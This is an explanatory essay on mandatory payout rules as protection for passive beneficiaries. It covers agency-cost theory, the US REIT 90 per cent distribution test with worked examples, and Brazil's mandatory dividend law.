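# Mandatory payout rules as protection for passive beneficiaries of managed wealth

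## What a payout rule is and what it can protect

A mandatory payout rule requires whoever manages a pool of capital to distribute a stated amount to the pool's beneficiaries. American real estate investment trusts (REITs), for example, are property companies that owe no corporate tax on the income they distribute, and they must pay out at least 90 per cent of their taxable income. Some countries require ordinary companies to pay a minimum dividend. American private foundations must spend part of their wealth on charity each year, and Alaska sends its residents a yearly payment from a fund built on oil revenue. Some recent proposals would extend payout rules to companies that develop AI.

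These rules serve passive beneficiaries, who have a right to returns from capital but take no part in managing it. Examples include a pensioner with a few hundred shares, a widow who lives on the income of a family trust, and a child in Anchorage who receives the Alaska Permanent Fund dividend. Their passivity is usually sensible. Easterbrook (1984) observed in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare* that when thousands of people hold shares in a firm, each of them rightly thinks that watching the managers would achieve little, so nobody watches.

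A passive beneficiary can lose in two ways. The first is retention, in which managers keep profit inside the firm or fund and spend it on things worth less than they cost. The beneficiary still has a claim on the money, but the claim shrinks in value. The second is diversion, in which managers take value out before anyone calculates profit, for example through inflated salaries or by overpaying for supplies from a company they also own. Economists class both as agency costs, meaning what owners lose because managers pursue other aims or because somebody has to watch them. A payout rule works directly against retention but does very little against diversion unless someone also polices how managers calculate profit.

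### The parts of a rule

Every payout rule has six parts: a base, a rate, a form of payment, a recipient, an enforcer, and someone who can amend it.

The rate is the percentage that must be paid out, and the base is the quantity it applies to, such as taxable income, accounting profit or market value. A payout of 90 per cent of a profit that managers can shrink may be smaller than 50 per cent of one they cannot, though public argument tends to focus on the rate because it is more visible. Market value is harder to shrink with bookkeeping, at least for assets that trade on an exchange. But a percentage of market value falls due even in a year when the pool has earned nothing, and the payment then reduces the capital.

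A payout is usually in cash or shares. Cash leaves the managers' control, while a dividend in new shares keeps the money in the firm and gives each owner more shares of the same company. Goshen's *Shareholder Dividend Options* proposes that company law require every firm to offer each shareholder, on fixed dates, a choice between cash and new shares worth that shareholder's part of the earnings. Owners who trusted the managers would take shares and the rest would take cash, so owners instead of managers would decide how much the firm retained.

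A payout rule needs to name its recipient because beneficiaries of the same pool can want opposite things. The person who receives a trust's yearly income gains from a high payout, often at the expense of the person who will receive the capital when the trust ends.

The enforcer is whoever can act when the money is not paid, such as a tax authority or a court hearing a beneficiary's suit. Without an enforcer, a payout rule is only a promise. The last part, the power to amend, may lie with a legislature, a shareholders' meeting or a judge who can vary a trust deed. If the people who can change the rule would also benefit from spending the retained money, beneficiaries should not rely on it much.

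The rules described so far are floors, which set the least that managers must pay out. A ceiling sets the most that anyone may withdraw. A floor protects today's beneficiaries from managers who hoard, while a ceiling protects the capital, and whoever will depend on it later, from people who would spend it now. Norway's limit on spending from its oil fund is a ceiling. Ordinary American company law also has a ceiling but no floor. It forbids dividends so large that they would endanger creditors, and it leaves the minimum to the directors, whom the courts will overrule only for fraud, bad faith or gross mismanagement. Goshen reported in 1995 that in a hundred years no American court had ordered a publicly traded company under its managers' control to raise the dividend on its common stock.

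### Why paying out can help owners

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) makes the best-known argument for getting money out of managers' hands. Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value, meaning those whose future receipts, discounted at the cost of capital, exceed their cost. The firm has no worthwhile use for this cash, so it should go to the owners. But managers have reasons to keep it. A bigger firm gives them more power, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms that reward middle managers with promotions need growth to create the posts. Managers who fund projects with the firm's own cash also avoid having to explain them to outside investors. Paying the cash out prevents managers from keeping it for these reasons.

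Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. But consumption had fallen, and the industry had more reserves and refining capacity than it needed, so it should have shrunk. Managers instead kept drilling and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, and Exxon acquired Vydec, which made office equipment. Jensen cited estimates that each dollar the industry spent on exploration and development yielded somewhere from less than 60 cents to 90 cents in value. Oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more such spending, whereas other industrial firms' share prices tended to rise when they announced investments.

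Oil is about as favourable a case for the theory as there could be, because a windfall and a shrinking market arrived together. Jensen expected much less trouble in fast-growing firms with plenty of profitable projects, because they have no free cash flow to waste. But large, mature firms generate a lot of it. *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* calculates that the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held $1.8 trillion in cash had they never paid dividends, instead of the $160 billion they did hold. The difference gives an idea of how much managers would have had available to waste, though the calculation cannot show that they would have wasted it.

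Easterbrook's *Two Agency-Cost Explanations of Dividends*, also from 1984, approaches the question differently. Companies often pay dividends and raise new capital at about the same time, which looks like a costly way of moving money in a circle. In a passage quoted in *Financing Payouts*, Easterbrook called the combination "downright inexplicable". He proposed that it brings outside scrutiny. A firm that has paid out its cash must go back to the capital markets to carry out its plans, and underwriters, investment bankers and new investors will examine its record closely before they commit money. The scattered shareholders therefore get an inspection that none of them would have paid for alone.

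Unlike Jensen's mechanism, this one can help even in a firm with good projects, since such a firm can get the money back by making its case to investors. But it does nothing for a pool that never raises outside money. A charitable foundation or a state oil fund can pay out every year without facing an underwriter, so its beneficiaries get only the benefit that Jensen described.

Listed companies can go a long time without selling new shares. According to figures Goshen collected, American corporations financed 74.7 per cent of their new investment from internal cash between 1981 and 1991, and the average listed firm sold additional shares once in 18.5 years. Goshen also described a 1973 study by William Baumol and colleagues of the returns firms earned on retained profit. Firms that had issued more than trivial amounts of new equity earned 11.2 per cent on their retained profit, while those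 that had issued hardly any earned about zero. This fits Easterbrook's argument, but firms with good projects are also more likely to seek new money, and Baumol's earlier work on the same question had drawn heavy criticism for its methods. REITs, whose payouts the law fixes, have since given economists a cleaner test.

Neither author was arguing for a law. Jensen thought dividend promises "weak" because managers can always cut the dividend later. He preferred debt because a lender who does not receive the interest can take the firm to bankruptcy court. A mandatory payout rule binds managers as debt does, but the sum due rises and falls with the base used to calculate it. The firm therefore owes less in a bad year, but managers also have a reason to make results look worse than they are.

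Easterbrook was openly sceptical of legal compulsion, arguing that founders who want to sell shares have their own reasons to offer credible protections, because buyers who expect mistreatment will pay less. Easterbrook conceded that markets do this imperfectly, but a legal rule has drawbacks too and would not necessarily do better. Later experience gives this view some support, since American public industrial firms greatly increased their payouts without any general law compelling them to pay. Kahle and Stulz (2020), in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, found that these firms' average yearly payout, after inflation, was more than three times larger in 2000–2019 than in 1971–1999. Higher payout rates accounted for 63 per cent of the increase and higher corporate income for the rest.

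Easterbrook's argument, however, depends on beneficiaries who chose to buy at a price that allowed for the risk. Heirs to a trust and residents of an oil state never negotiated a price, and most of them cannot sell their position and leave. The case for a binding floor seems much stronger for them than for buyers of listed shares.

### When payout changes nothing, or does harm

Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani's 1961 paper *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares* showed that, under certain assumptions, dividend policy has no effect on owners' total wealth. Suppose a company will be worth 1,000 once it has spent its 100 in cash on a new plant. It can pay the 100 to its shareholders and sell 100 of new shares to fund the plant. The old owners then have 100 in cash and 900 in shares, because the new shareholders own the remaining 100. If the company pays nothing, the old owners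 have the same total, all of it in shares. Any of them who wants cash can sell a tenth of their shares, which economists call a homemade dividend.

The result holds the company's investments fixed and leaves out taxes and trading costs. *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance* (DeAngelo and Karpoff, 2026) points out that it also assumes no agency costs, because with agency costs a change in financing changes what managers invest in. Once managers can hold cash back, the value of the shares depends on the present value of everything the firm eventually distributes. The timing still makes no difference, provided that the retained cash earns a fair return and eventually reaches the owners. If it never reaches them, shareholders can't make up for the loss with homemade dividends, because the share price already reflects the missing cash and they would be selling at that reduced price.

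Economists still disagree about how to describe this. DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006), in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*, argued that Miller and Modigliani's assumptions in effect force the firm to pay out all its free cash flow, so the theorem never compares firms that pay out more with firms that pay out less. Douglas Diamond replied, in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (2015), that Miller and Modigliani would have agreed that hoarding cash can change a firm's value, but would have called it an investment decision. The label hardly matters to a passive beneficiary, because on both accounts owners lose when managers use their money poorly, and a payout rule is one way to prevent that.

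A payout rule can also stop managers from putting money to good use. *Payout policy, financial flexibility, and agency costs of free cash flow* (Oded, 2020) presents a model in which dividends prevent waste by forcing cash out of the firm, but cause underinvestment if the firm later needs that cash for its operations. The firm can try to raise the money again, but issuing new securities is expensive, and shareholders may already have paid tax on the dividend.

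### A worked example

If a firm earns $100 and each dollar its managers retain is worth only 60 cents to the owners, the owners hold $60 of value when nothing is paid out. Under a rule that requires a 90 per cent payout, they receive $90 in cash and the retained $10 is worth $6 to them, for a total of $96. If the managers book $20 of needless costs before reporting profit, they still comply fully with the rule, but profit falls to $80. The owners then receive $72 in cash and the retained $8 is worth $4.80 to them, for a total of $76.80.

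More generally, the owners have (E − d) × [p + (1 − p)v], where E is the firm's earnings, d is the amount managers divert, p is the payout rate and v is the value of a retained dollar. The table applies the formula to three values of v.

| Worth of a retained dollar | No payout | 90% payout | 90% payout after 20 of needless cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 96 | 76.8 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
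| 1.20 | 120 | 102 | 81.6 |

The top row shows the case Jensen describes. In the middle row, payout makes no difference, as in Miller and Modigliani. The bottom row shows a firm that has good projects but cannot raise the money again after paying it out, so the rule costs its owners 18.

The sixty-cent figure is invented but plausible. It is near the bottom of the range Jensen cited for oil exploration. *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings (2007)* estimates that investors value a dollar of cash in a poorly governed firm at 42 to 88 cents. Other economists have questioned the method, partly because its results also imply that well-governed firms leave implausibly profitable projects unfunded.

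The rule also gives managers more reason to pad the accounts. With no payout requirement, they control the whole 100 whether they call it cost or profit, so they have little reason to disguise anything. Under the 90 per cent rule, every dollar they book as cost lets them keep control of 90 cents they would otherwise have to pay out. If needless costs exceed 37.5, the owners have less than the 60 they would have held with no rule and honest accounts.

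Raising the payout rate is a poor remedy for needless cost. When the needless cost is 20, raising the rate from 90 to 100 per cent increases what the owners get from 76.8 to 80. Keeping the rate at 90 per cent and cutting the needless cost to 10 increases it to 86.4.

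## Real estate investment trusts and the 90 per cent rule

Before 1960, an American who invested in a property company was usually taxed twice, because the company paid tax on its profit and the investor paid tax on the dividend. Savers in mutual funds, which pool money to buy shares and bonds, already avoided most of this, because a fund that distributed at least 90 per cent of its ordinary income paid tax only on what it kept. The Senate Finance Committee's *Real Estate Investment Trusts* (1956), a report on a bill that did not become law, recommended the same treatment for people who pooled their money to buy property. Pooling would let them spread their risk, pay for expert advice and finance projects that none of them could finance alone. The committee also hoped to ease a shortage of private capital for housing, offices and factories.

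The committee took the 90 per cent figure from the mutual fund rules. Its stated reasons were equal tax treatment and the supply of capital, not a worry that managers would hoard profit, so any protection the payout rule gave shareholders was largely a side effect. The committee did worry about companies using the tax relief to run businesses. Under the 1956 bill, a trust needed at least 100 owners, five or fewer people could not hold more than half of it, and it could collect rent from a hotel but not manage one.

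President Eisenhower signed the REIT provisions on 14 September 1960 as part of the Cigar Excise Tax Extension Act, Stabenow told the Senate in *50th Anniversary of Real Estate Investment Trusts* (2010). Around 40 countries have since used the American approach as a model, according to *The History of REITs* by Nareit, the industry's association.

### How the test works

A REIT deducts the dividends it pays from its taxable income and owes corporate tax, at the ordinary rate of 21 per cent, on whatever is left. It can use this deduction only if it distributes enough. The minimum is 90 per cent of taxable income in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, the federal government's own text of the tax law, in a copy from February 2026. The company calculates the required amount as follows:

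1. It starts with its taxable income before any deduction for dividends. Running costs, interest and depreciation have already come off.
2. It leaves out net capital gain, which is broadly the profit on buildings it sold after holding them for more than a year.
3. It takes 90 per cent of the result. It adds 90 per cent of any after-tax income from foreclosure property, meaning property it took over when a borrower or tenant defaulted.
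4. It subtracts part of any income that it must report for tax but has not received in cash, such as a debt that a lender has forgiven. Only the amount above 5 per cent of taxable income comes off.

Suppose a company's taxable income is 20, of which 3 is forgiven debt. The forgiven debt exceeds five per cent of taxable income by 2, so the company must distribute 16 instead of 18.

Capital gains fall outside the minimum, so a REIT that sells a building at a profit can keep the whole gain and pay corporate tax on it. Shareholders then report their part of the gain on their own tax returns and claim credit for the tax the company paid. They don't lose the money, but the REIT decides how to use it.

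The minimum payout began at 90 per cent of taxable income. An Act of 1976 raised it to 95 per cent for tax years from 1980, and an Act of 1999 returned it to 90 per cent from 2001. A trust with taxable income of 20 must distribute 19 at the higher rate and 18 at the lower.

REITs also have some freedom over when they pay. A dividend declared in the last three months of the year and paid in January counts for the old year. Under Tax Notes' *Dividends paid by real estate investment trust after close of taxable year*, a REIT can also count a dividend that it declares before its tax return is due and pays within twelve months of the year's end. But this later payment can trigger the tax in Justia's *Excise tax on undistributed income of real estate investment trusts* (2021), which is 4 per cent of the amount by which the calendar year's distributions fall short of 85 per cent of ordinary income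 plus 95 per cent of capital gains. A company with ordinary income of 20 that pays 10 during the year and 10 the following summer passes the 90 per cent test, but it should have distributed 17 within the year, so it owes 4 per cent of 7, or 0.28. Borrowing the money for those months might cost about as much, so the tax discourages delay only mildly.

A company may learn years later that it distributed too little, for example because an audit raised its taxable income. It can make up the shortfall with a deficiency dividend under another part of GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*. The company must pay the dividend within 90 days of the formal determination that its income was higher, and must claim the deduction within 120 days of that determination. A court judgment or an agreement with the tax authority counts as a determination. Since 2004, so does a statement that the company attaches to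 its own amended return, so it can correct a mistake without waiting for an auditor to find it. The company owes interest on the whole late dividend, as if it were unpaid tax. A company that committed fraud cannot use this remedy.

A REIT that misses the test and does not make up the shortfall loses its special tax treatment for that year. It then owes corporate tax on its entire income and cannot deduct the dividends it paid. The Treasury can waive the test if the company fell short because of distributions it had already made to satisfy the excise tax.

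### One year's accounts

The table shows a hypothetical REIT that collects 100 in rent, first with a manager's fee of 5 and then with a fee of 10.

| | Fee of 5 | Fee of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 100 | 100 |
| Running costs | 30 | 30 |
| Interest | 20 | 20 |
| Manager's fee | 5 | 10 |
| **Cash left** | **45** | **40** |
| Depreciation | 25 | 25 |
| **Taxable income** | **20** | **15** |
| **Required payout (90%)** | **18** | **13.5** |
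| Cash the company may keep, before tax | 27 | 26.5 |

With a fee of 5, the company must distribute 90 per cent of its taxable income but only 40 per cent of its cash. The gap comes from depreciation, a deduction for the ageing of the buildings that takes no cash out of the company. Some of the retained cash will go on repairs, but well-kept buildings often hold their value, so the managers can use much of it as they choose.

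Doubling the manager's fee from 5 to 10 lowers the REIT's taxable income by 5. Because the REIT must pay out 90 per cent of that income, the required payout falls by 4.5, and the cash that stays in the company falls by only 0.5. Interest paid to lenders lowers the required payout in the same way, so a REIT that borrows enough can have no legal obligation to pay its shareholders anything.

### Dividends paid in shares

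The company need not pay even the 18 entirely in cash. In 2003 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, began to approve dividends paid largely in new shares, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *IRS Issues Guidance on RIC and REIT Stock Distributions*. The IRS gave these approvals in private rulings for individual companies, generally on condition that at least 20 per cent of the dividend was in cash. During the financial crisis it allowed all REITs to pay as little as 10 per cent in cash for distributions made in 2008 and 2009.

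After the crisis measures ended, the IRS went back to issuing private rulings with a 20 per cent cash minimum, according to Hunton's *IRS Issues New Cash Stock Dividend Guidance for REITs*. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2017-45* (2017) then made 20 per cent the general minimum for REITs that file public reports with the securities regulator. It applies to distributions declared from 11 August 2017 and has no end date. In May 2020 the IRS temporarily cut the minimum to 10 per cent again, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Rev. Proc.: REIT, RIC Cash Preservation, Liquidity Safe Harbor Reduced* (2020). Faegre Drinker's *IRS Eases Liquidity Requirements for Publicly Offered RICs and REITs* attributes the cut to the companies' need for cash during the COVID-19 pandemic.

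Under the 2017 procedure, each shareholder chooses between cash and new shares of the same market value, but the company may cap the total cash. In the example, a company that must distribute 18 could pay 3.6 in cash and issue new shares worth 14.4. If it has two shareholders, each owed 9, and both ask for cash, each gets 1.8 in cash and 7.2 in shares. If one prefers shares, the other can have the whole 3.6 in cash. At the 10 per cent minimum, the two would have only 1.8 in cash between them. The IRS treats the new shares as cash, so the company deducts the full 18 and the shareholders owe tax on all of it.

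Unlike Goshen's proposal, the IRS procedure lets the managers decide how much cash is available. With a fee of 5 and a 20 per cent cash minimum, they can keep 41.4 of the 45 in the company. The IRS still had a reasonable case for the lower minimum in 2008 and 2020. A landlord that must raise cash when lenders are refusing new loans may have to sell buildings cheaply, and its shareholders would also bear that loss.

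### What REITs pay in practice

Most REITs would pay close to the legal minimum if it determined what they pay. *Dividend Policy and Cash Flow Uncertainty* (Bradley, Capozza and Seguin, 1998) uses 416 yearly observations from 1985 to 1992 on 75 American REITs that owned buildings instead of mortgages. The minimum was then 95 per cent. The buildings earned about 9 per cent of the value of the companies' assets each year. Overheads took 1 percentage point of this and interest took 3, leaving 5, split about equally between depreciation and net income. Because depreciation uses no cash, the average company had about twice as much cash as it had to distribute.

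REIT dividends averaged about twice net income, and the median REIT paid out 100 per cent of its cash flow. REITs paid no dividend in 3 per cent of the observations. A few heavily indebted REITs could do this because they had no positive income for the 90 per cent rule to apply to.

Payouts above the minimum remained common in the following years. Lee and Slawson, in *Monitoring and Dividend Policies of REITs under Asymmetric Information*, examined 332 yearly observations of REITs that owned buildings, from 1988 to 1998. The REIT paid more than the 95 per cent minimum in 75.9 per cent of them. The average dividend was $31.9 million a year, of which $7.2 million was above the minimum. These figures are approximate, because Lee and Slawson used pre-tax profit from the published accounts instead of taxable income. Researchers often have to do this, since REITs need not publish the tax breakdown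 of their dividends and many don't.

Economists have offered two main explanations for the extra payments. Jensen and Easterbrook argue that dividends reduce agency costs by keeping cash away from managers who might misuse it. The signalling explanation is that managers who expect strong cash flow set a high dividend to convince investors of it. Investors believe them because a company that sets its dividend too high will have to cut it later, and cuts harm the company.

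Wang, Erickson and Gau supported the agency-cost explanation in *Dividend Policies and Dividend Announcement Effects for Real Estate Investment Trusts* (1993). According to Lee and Slawson, the study found that REITs that had earned higher returns on their assets paid out less, as one would expect if shareholders are more willing to leave money with managers who have used it well.

Bradley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by looking at risk. When a company's cash flow swings widely, its shareholders cannot easily tell bad management from bad luck, so if dividends exist to restrain managers, risky companies should pay out more. But if managers mainly want to avoid a future cut, risky companies should pay out less, because a lower dividend is easier to maintain when cash flow falls. The riskier REITs paid less. A 10 per cent increase in the ratio of debt to assets was associated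 with dividends about 4 per cent lower, and REITs that were small or had all their buildings in one region also paid less.

Managers had good reason to avoid dividend cuts. Bradley and colleagues found that, after allowing for changes in cash flow, REITs that cut their dividends by any amount returned about 11 percentage points less over the year than those that did not. Some of this difference may reflect bad news that investors learned from other sources, since the fall in the three days around the announcement was only about 1 per cent.

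Lee and Slawson argue that risk cannot settle the question. A company with unsteady cash flow needs expensive outside money more often, so the agency-cost theory can also predict lower dividends for risky companies. Their objection seems logically sound to me, and it leaves Bradley and colleagues' result open to either interpretation.

They therefore looked only at dividends above the minimum, and separated REITs by how closely outsiders monitored their managers. They counted a REIT as monitored if it had large outside shareholders, or if its share price was high relative to its book value, which suggests it plans to grow and will return to the capital markets for money. The agency-cost explanation fitted better in the 130 observations with little monitoring. For example, dividends above the minimum rose with the number of shareholders, and scattered shareholders monitor managers least. The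 results for the 165 monitored observations were mixed. Contrary to the theory, monitored REITs that grew faster paid out more above the minimum instead of saving the cash for expansion.

Share prices give some further support to the agency-cost view. Chong, Ting and Cheng (2017), in *The Performance of Externally Managed REITs in Asia*, review American research in which investors valued both required and voluntary dividends. Investors valued voluntary dividends more when a REIT had an opaque structure and, though the evidence is less clear, when insiders held a majority of its board seats.

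A REIT that distributes most of its cash must pay for growth with outside capital, so Easterbrook's argument about scrutiny from new investors should apply to it. American REITs that pay larger dividends above the required minimum do tend to grow faster with outside money, and the link is stronger among those that issue new shares and debt. But a company that can raise money easily can also afford a generous dividend, so the cause may run the other way. When economists use figures from actual tax forms, they have only 95 yearly observations from 43 companies, and the link keeps the same direction but is no longer statistically significant.

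### Outside managers and their fees

Many Asian REITs have no managers of their own and pay a separate company to run them. Chong and colleagues studied REITs in Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong and Malaysia from 2002 to 2012 and concluded that agency costs persisted despite the payout rule and affected performance. They measured these costs mainly through expense ratios and income volatility, not through the management fees themselves. High overheads tended to last, and a REIT whose ratio of overheads to sales was 1 point higher in one year had a ratio about 0.3 points higher in the next, other things being equal.

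The study provides less evidence on whether spare cash causes the waste. Higher free cash flow was associated with either higher or lower expense ratios, depending on how Chong and colleagues defined it, and none of these associations was statistically significant with more cautious standard errors. In most estimates, REITs with higher payout ratios also had higher overheads, but this doesn't necessarily mean that payouts fail to restrain spending. The payout ratio is dividends divided by net income, and high overheads reduce net income, so a wasteful REIT can have a high payout ratio without paying its shareholders more.

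Under the American tax code published on GovInfo, a REIT owes a 100 per cent tax on income that it shifts to or from its own taxable subsidiary through artificial rents, interest or service charges. Congress wrote those provisions to protect tax revenue. The section that contains the 90 per cent test does not similarly limit what a REIT pays an outside manager, even though an excessive fee reduces the required dividend almost one for one.

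### Whether the rule or the tax advantage does the work

The 90 per cent minimum and the dividend deduction are separate rules, and Congress could have enacted the deduction alone. The table shows the corporate tax, at 21 per cent, that a REIT with taxable income of 20 would owe in each case.

| Dividends paid | Tax with the deduction alone | Tax with the deduction and the 90% minimum |
|---|---|---|
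| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 17 | 0.63 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 4.20 |
| 0 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

With only the deduction for dividends, a company could retain as much as it liked and pay 21 cents of tax on each dollar retained. The 90 per cent minimum penalises falling just short: a company with $20 of income that distributes $17 instead of $18 owes ten times as much tax. But if managers want to distribute nothing, the minimum adds no cost. The company can lose at most its tax advantage, so the rule can be no stronger than that advantage.

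The advantage has shrunk as corporate tax rates have fallen. The law reprinted by the Senate Finance Committee in 1956 taxed most corporate profit at 52 per cent. At that rate, a REIT with taxable income of 20 would have owed 10.4 if it lost its status, compared with 4.2 today. The penalty for withholding dividends is therefore less than half what it was, although the required percentage is the same.

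Neither the tax saving nor the legal minimum explains why REITs paid about twice their net income in the years that Bradley and colleagues studied. The tax saving ends once a company has distributed all its taxable income, and the legal minimum is lower than that. Fear of a falling share price and the need to raise new capital probably explain much of the excess. Shareholders' taxes may also play a part, because shareholders generally owe no immediate tax on distributions that exceed the company's earnings.

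REITs provide limited evidence about the effects of compulsory payouts. All American REITs face the same minimum, so comparing them with one another cannot show what they would pay without it. The 2001 cut in the minimum from 95 to 90 per cent also tells us little about its effect, because most companies were already paying more than either figure required.

When a REIT breaks the rule, its shareholders bear the penalty. If the managers in the example distribute nothing and do not make up the shortfall, the company owes 4.2 in tax instead of 0.42, while the managers still collect their fee of 5. A manager whose fee is a percentage of assets could earn more in later years, because the retained cash adds to the assets. Managers may suffer if they own shares or if shareholders can replace them, but the tax code does not fine them for the missed dividend. It also gives shareholders no right to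 collect that dividend, so they must rely on ordinary company law, which sets no minimum payout.

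## Laws that force ordinary companies to pay dividends

A few countries require ordinary companies to pay dividends, even if they seek no tax advantage like the one REITs receive. *Parecer SEI Nº 13665/2022/ME* (2022), an opinion by the Secretariat for Economic Monitoring (SEAE) in Brazil's economy ministry, identifies these countries as Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Greece and Venezuela. If a company's bylaws set no other figure, it must distribute 30 per cent of its profit in Chile and 50 per cent in Colombia. The Greek minimum is 35 per cent, though a large enough majority of shareholders can cut it to 10 per cent.

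### A substitute for stronger shareholder rights

*Law and Finance*, a 1998 paper by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, offered weak investor protection as an explanation for mandatory dividends. It compared investors' legal rights in 49 countries and found that these rights and law enforcement were weakest in countries whose commercial law descends from the French civil code. Only countries in this group had mandatory dividends.

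They suggested that such countries use simple, rigid rules to make up for weak rights and weak courts. Flexible rules are probably better where courts work well, because shareholders can sue if managers cheat them in a way nobody foresaw. But a rule that is easy to enforce may protect shareholders more where courts work badly. A judge who has to decide whether a company overpaid a supplier belonging to its main shareholder must find out what the goods were worth, but needs only the accounts to decide whether the company paid out 25 per cent of its reported profit. Somebody still has to check that the accounts are honest, and a country with weak courts may not do that well either.

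A second study by the same economists, published in 2000, gives a reason to prefer stronger shareholder rights. SEAE reports that the study found higher dividends in common-law countries, whose legal systems derive from England's, than in French-law countries. Within the common-law group, fast-growing companies paid less than slow-growing ones. Shareholders with strong rights seem to demand cash when a company has few good projects and leave it in the company when there are many. A fixed percentage does not adjust to a company's prospects in this way. According to the study, mandatory dividends also may not protect minority shareholders much, because companies can use legal loopholes to pay less.

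### How Brazil's rule works

Brazil's rule dates from its 1976 company law. Before then, companies often added their profits to capital and gave shareholders bonus shares. Brazilians called the shares of companies that paid regular dividends "widows' shares", because their owners had an income without having to sell anything. The law's drafters wanted shareholders to receive part of the profits again, but recognised that a single rule would not suit companies of different ages and profitability.

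Article 202 of the law entitles shareholders to the part of yearly profit set in the company's bylaws. If the bylaws are silent, the company must distribute half of its adjusted net profit. Shareholders can amend silent bylaws to add a percentage, but it must be at least 25 per cent. In SEAE's view, the drafters meant the higher default to push existing companies to write a dividend policy into their bylaws, where managers could not easily change it.

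The company calculates the mandatory dividend as follows:

1. It starts with its net profit for the year.
2. It subtracts its contribution to the legal reserve, a compulsory cushion against losses. The contribution is 5 per cent of net profit each year until the reserve reaches 20 per cent of the company's share capital.
3. It subtracts money set aside for a probable future loss, and adds back any such money from earlier years that it no longer needs.
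4. It applies the percentage in its bylaws, or 50 per cent if they are silent.

Suppose a company earns 100, puts 5 in the legal reserve and sets aside 15 for a lawsuit it expects to lose. Its adjusted profit is 80, so it owes a dividend of 20 at the usual 25 per cent, or 40 if its bylaws don't specify a dividend. It may defer part of the dividend if it has not yet realised most of its profit, for example because the profit consists of a subsidiary's undistributed earnings. If it owes 20 but has realised only 12, it can pay 12 now and the other 8 when the money arrives, unless later losses have used it up.

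Companies do not seem to have shrunk the base by setting money aside for future losses, although this looks easy to do. *Regras de Dividendo Mínimo Obrigatório*, a chapter of a 2010 master's dissertation by Theo Cotrim Martins, found no company that did so between 1994 and 2009. Companies do keep large reserves for expansion, but these come out of the profit left after the mandatory dividend.

A company can skip the dividend in any year when its managers tell the annual meeting that it cannot afford the payment. A listed company must then send its reasons to the securities regulator, the CVM, within five days. The unpaid amount goes into a special reserve, and the company must distribute it as soon as its finances allow, unless losses have used it up. Most unlisted companies can also pay less than the minimum, or nothing, if no shareholder at the meeting objects.

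### Why most companies promise 25 per cent

According to Martins, a 2001 reform let companies choose a payout below 25 per cent when they first sell shares to the public. A company that is already listed can also go below 25 per cent, but its voting shareholders must approve the change and it must offer to buy out non-voting shareholders who disagree.

SEAE lists three companies that used this freedom to promise only 0.001 per cent of profit in their bylaws, including the oil producers Petro Rio and Enauta. At that rate, a company with an adjusted profit of R$1 billion owes its shareholders R$10,000, compared with R$250 million at 25 per cent.

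Such companies are rare. Of 287 listed companies in a study that SEAE cites, 89 per cent promised exactly 25 per cent, 9 per cent promised more and 2 per cent promised less. SEAE attributes the pattern largely to two other articles of the company law. One lets managers receive a share of profits only if the bylaws set the mandatory dividend at 25 per cent or more, and only for years in which shareholders receive it. The other lets non-voting shares trade on the market only if they carry one of three advantages, one of which is a right to share in a dividend of at least 25 per cent. A company can avoid both restrictions by issuing only voting shares and paying its managers in other ways.

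Brazil's link between managers' pay and the dividend is an unusually direct form of enforcement, because a manager who withholds the dividend can lose a bonus. When a REIT misses its minimum payout, the shareholders bear the tax penalty. Lawyers disagree, though, about whether the Brazilian restriction covers every kind of profit share, and managers can ask for a higher salary instead.

### The form of payment

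Brazilian companies can pay part of the mandatory dividend as "interest on equity". Shareholders receive it much like a dividend, but the company deducts it from its taxable profit. At the tax rates in force from 1996 to 2015, each 100 paid this way cut the company's tax by 34. An individual shareholder paid tax of 15 on it, so the company and the shareholder together saved 19. A pension fund paid no tax on it, so the company and the fund together saved the full 34.

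A large company that held shares could owe 43.25 on the same payment, so the combined tax bill rose by 9.25. If such a company controls the firm, it may prefer ordinary dividends even though they cost pensioners and small investors money. In a sample of 404 Brazilian companies over 12 years, about 40 per cent of those that could have used the deduction paid only ordinary dividends. Some may have had other reasons, but by making this choice a controlling shareholder can fully obey a payout rule and still leave other owners with less.

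### Who gains from retained profit

The conflict in Brazil is mostly between controlling shareholders and other shareholders, whereas Jensen and Easterbrook wrote mainly about conflict between managers and scattered owners. *Taxation, corporate governance and dividend policy in Brazil* describes a company law under which non-voting shares could make up two-thirds of a company's equity. Someone who held just over half of the remaining third could control the company with about 17 per cent of its shares. That person would receive only about 17 centavos of each real paid in dividends but decide how the company used all the money it retained.

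In the dissertation *Leis de dividendo mínimo obrigatório protegem acionistas minoritários?*, Martins (2010) tested whether the mandatory dividend restrains these shareholders. Martins and supervisor Walter Novaes published an article with the same main conclusions in 2012.

The first test compared the payouts of 83 non-financial companies listed on the São Paulo exchange between 2005 and 2009 with the percentage of net profit specified in their bylaws. Of these companies, 35 (42 per cent) paid out less than specified. Martins attributed the shortfall to legal loopholes and found no case on the CVM's website challenging the payouts of any company in the sample.

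The 42 per cent figure probably overstates evasion, because it compares dividends with net profit before the lawful deductions. For example, a company that earns 100, puts the compulsory 5 in its legal reserve and pays out 25 per cent of the remaining 95 distributes 23.75. By this measure it falls short of its 25 per cent promise, even though it has obeyed the law.

Martins nevertheless concluded that the rule raises dividends. From 1994 to 2009, the average dividend yield (the yearly dividend divided by the share price) was 4.2 per cent in Brazil and 1.89 per cent for the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. The rule may not explain all of the difference. Brazil did not tax shareholders on ordinary dividends at the time, so they had more reason to want them. Investors who fear mistreatment will also pay less for shares, and a lower share price raises the yield.

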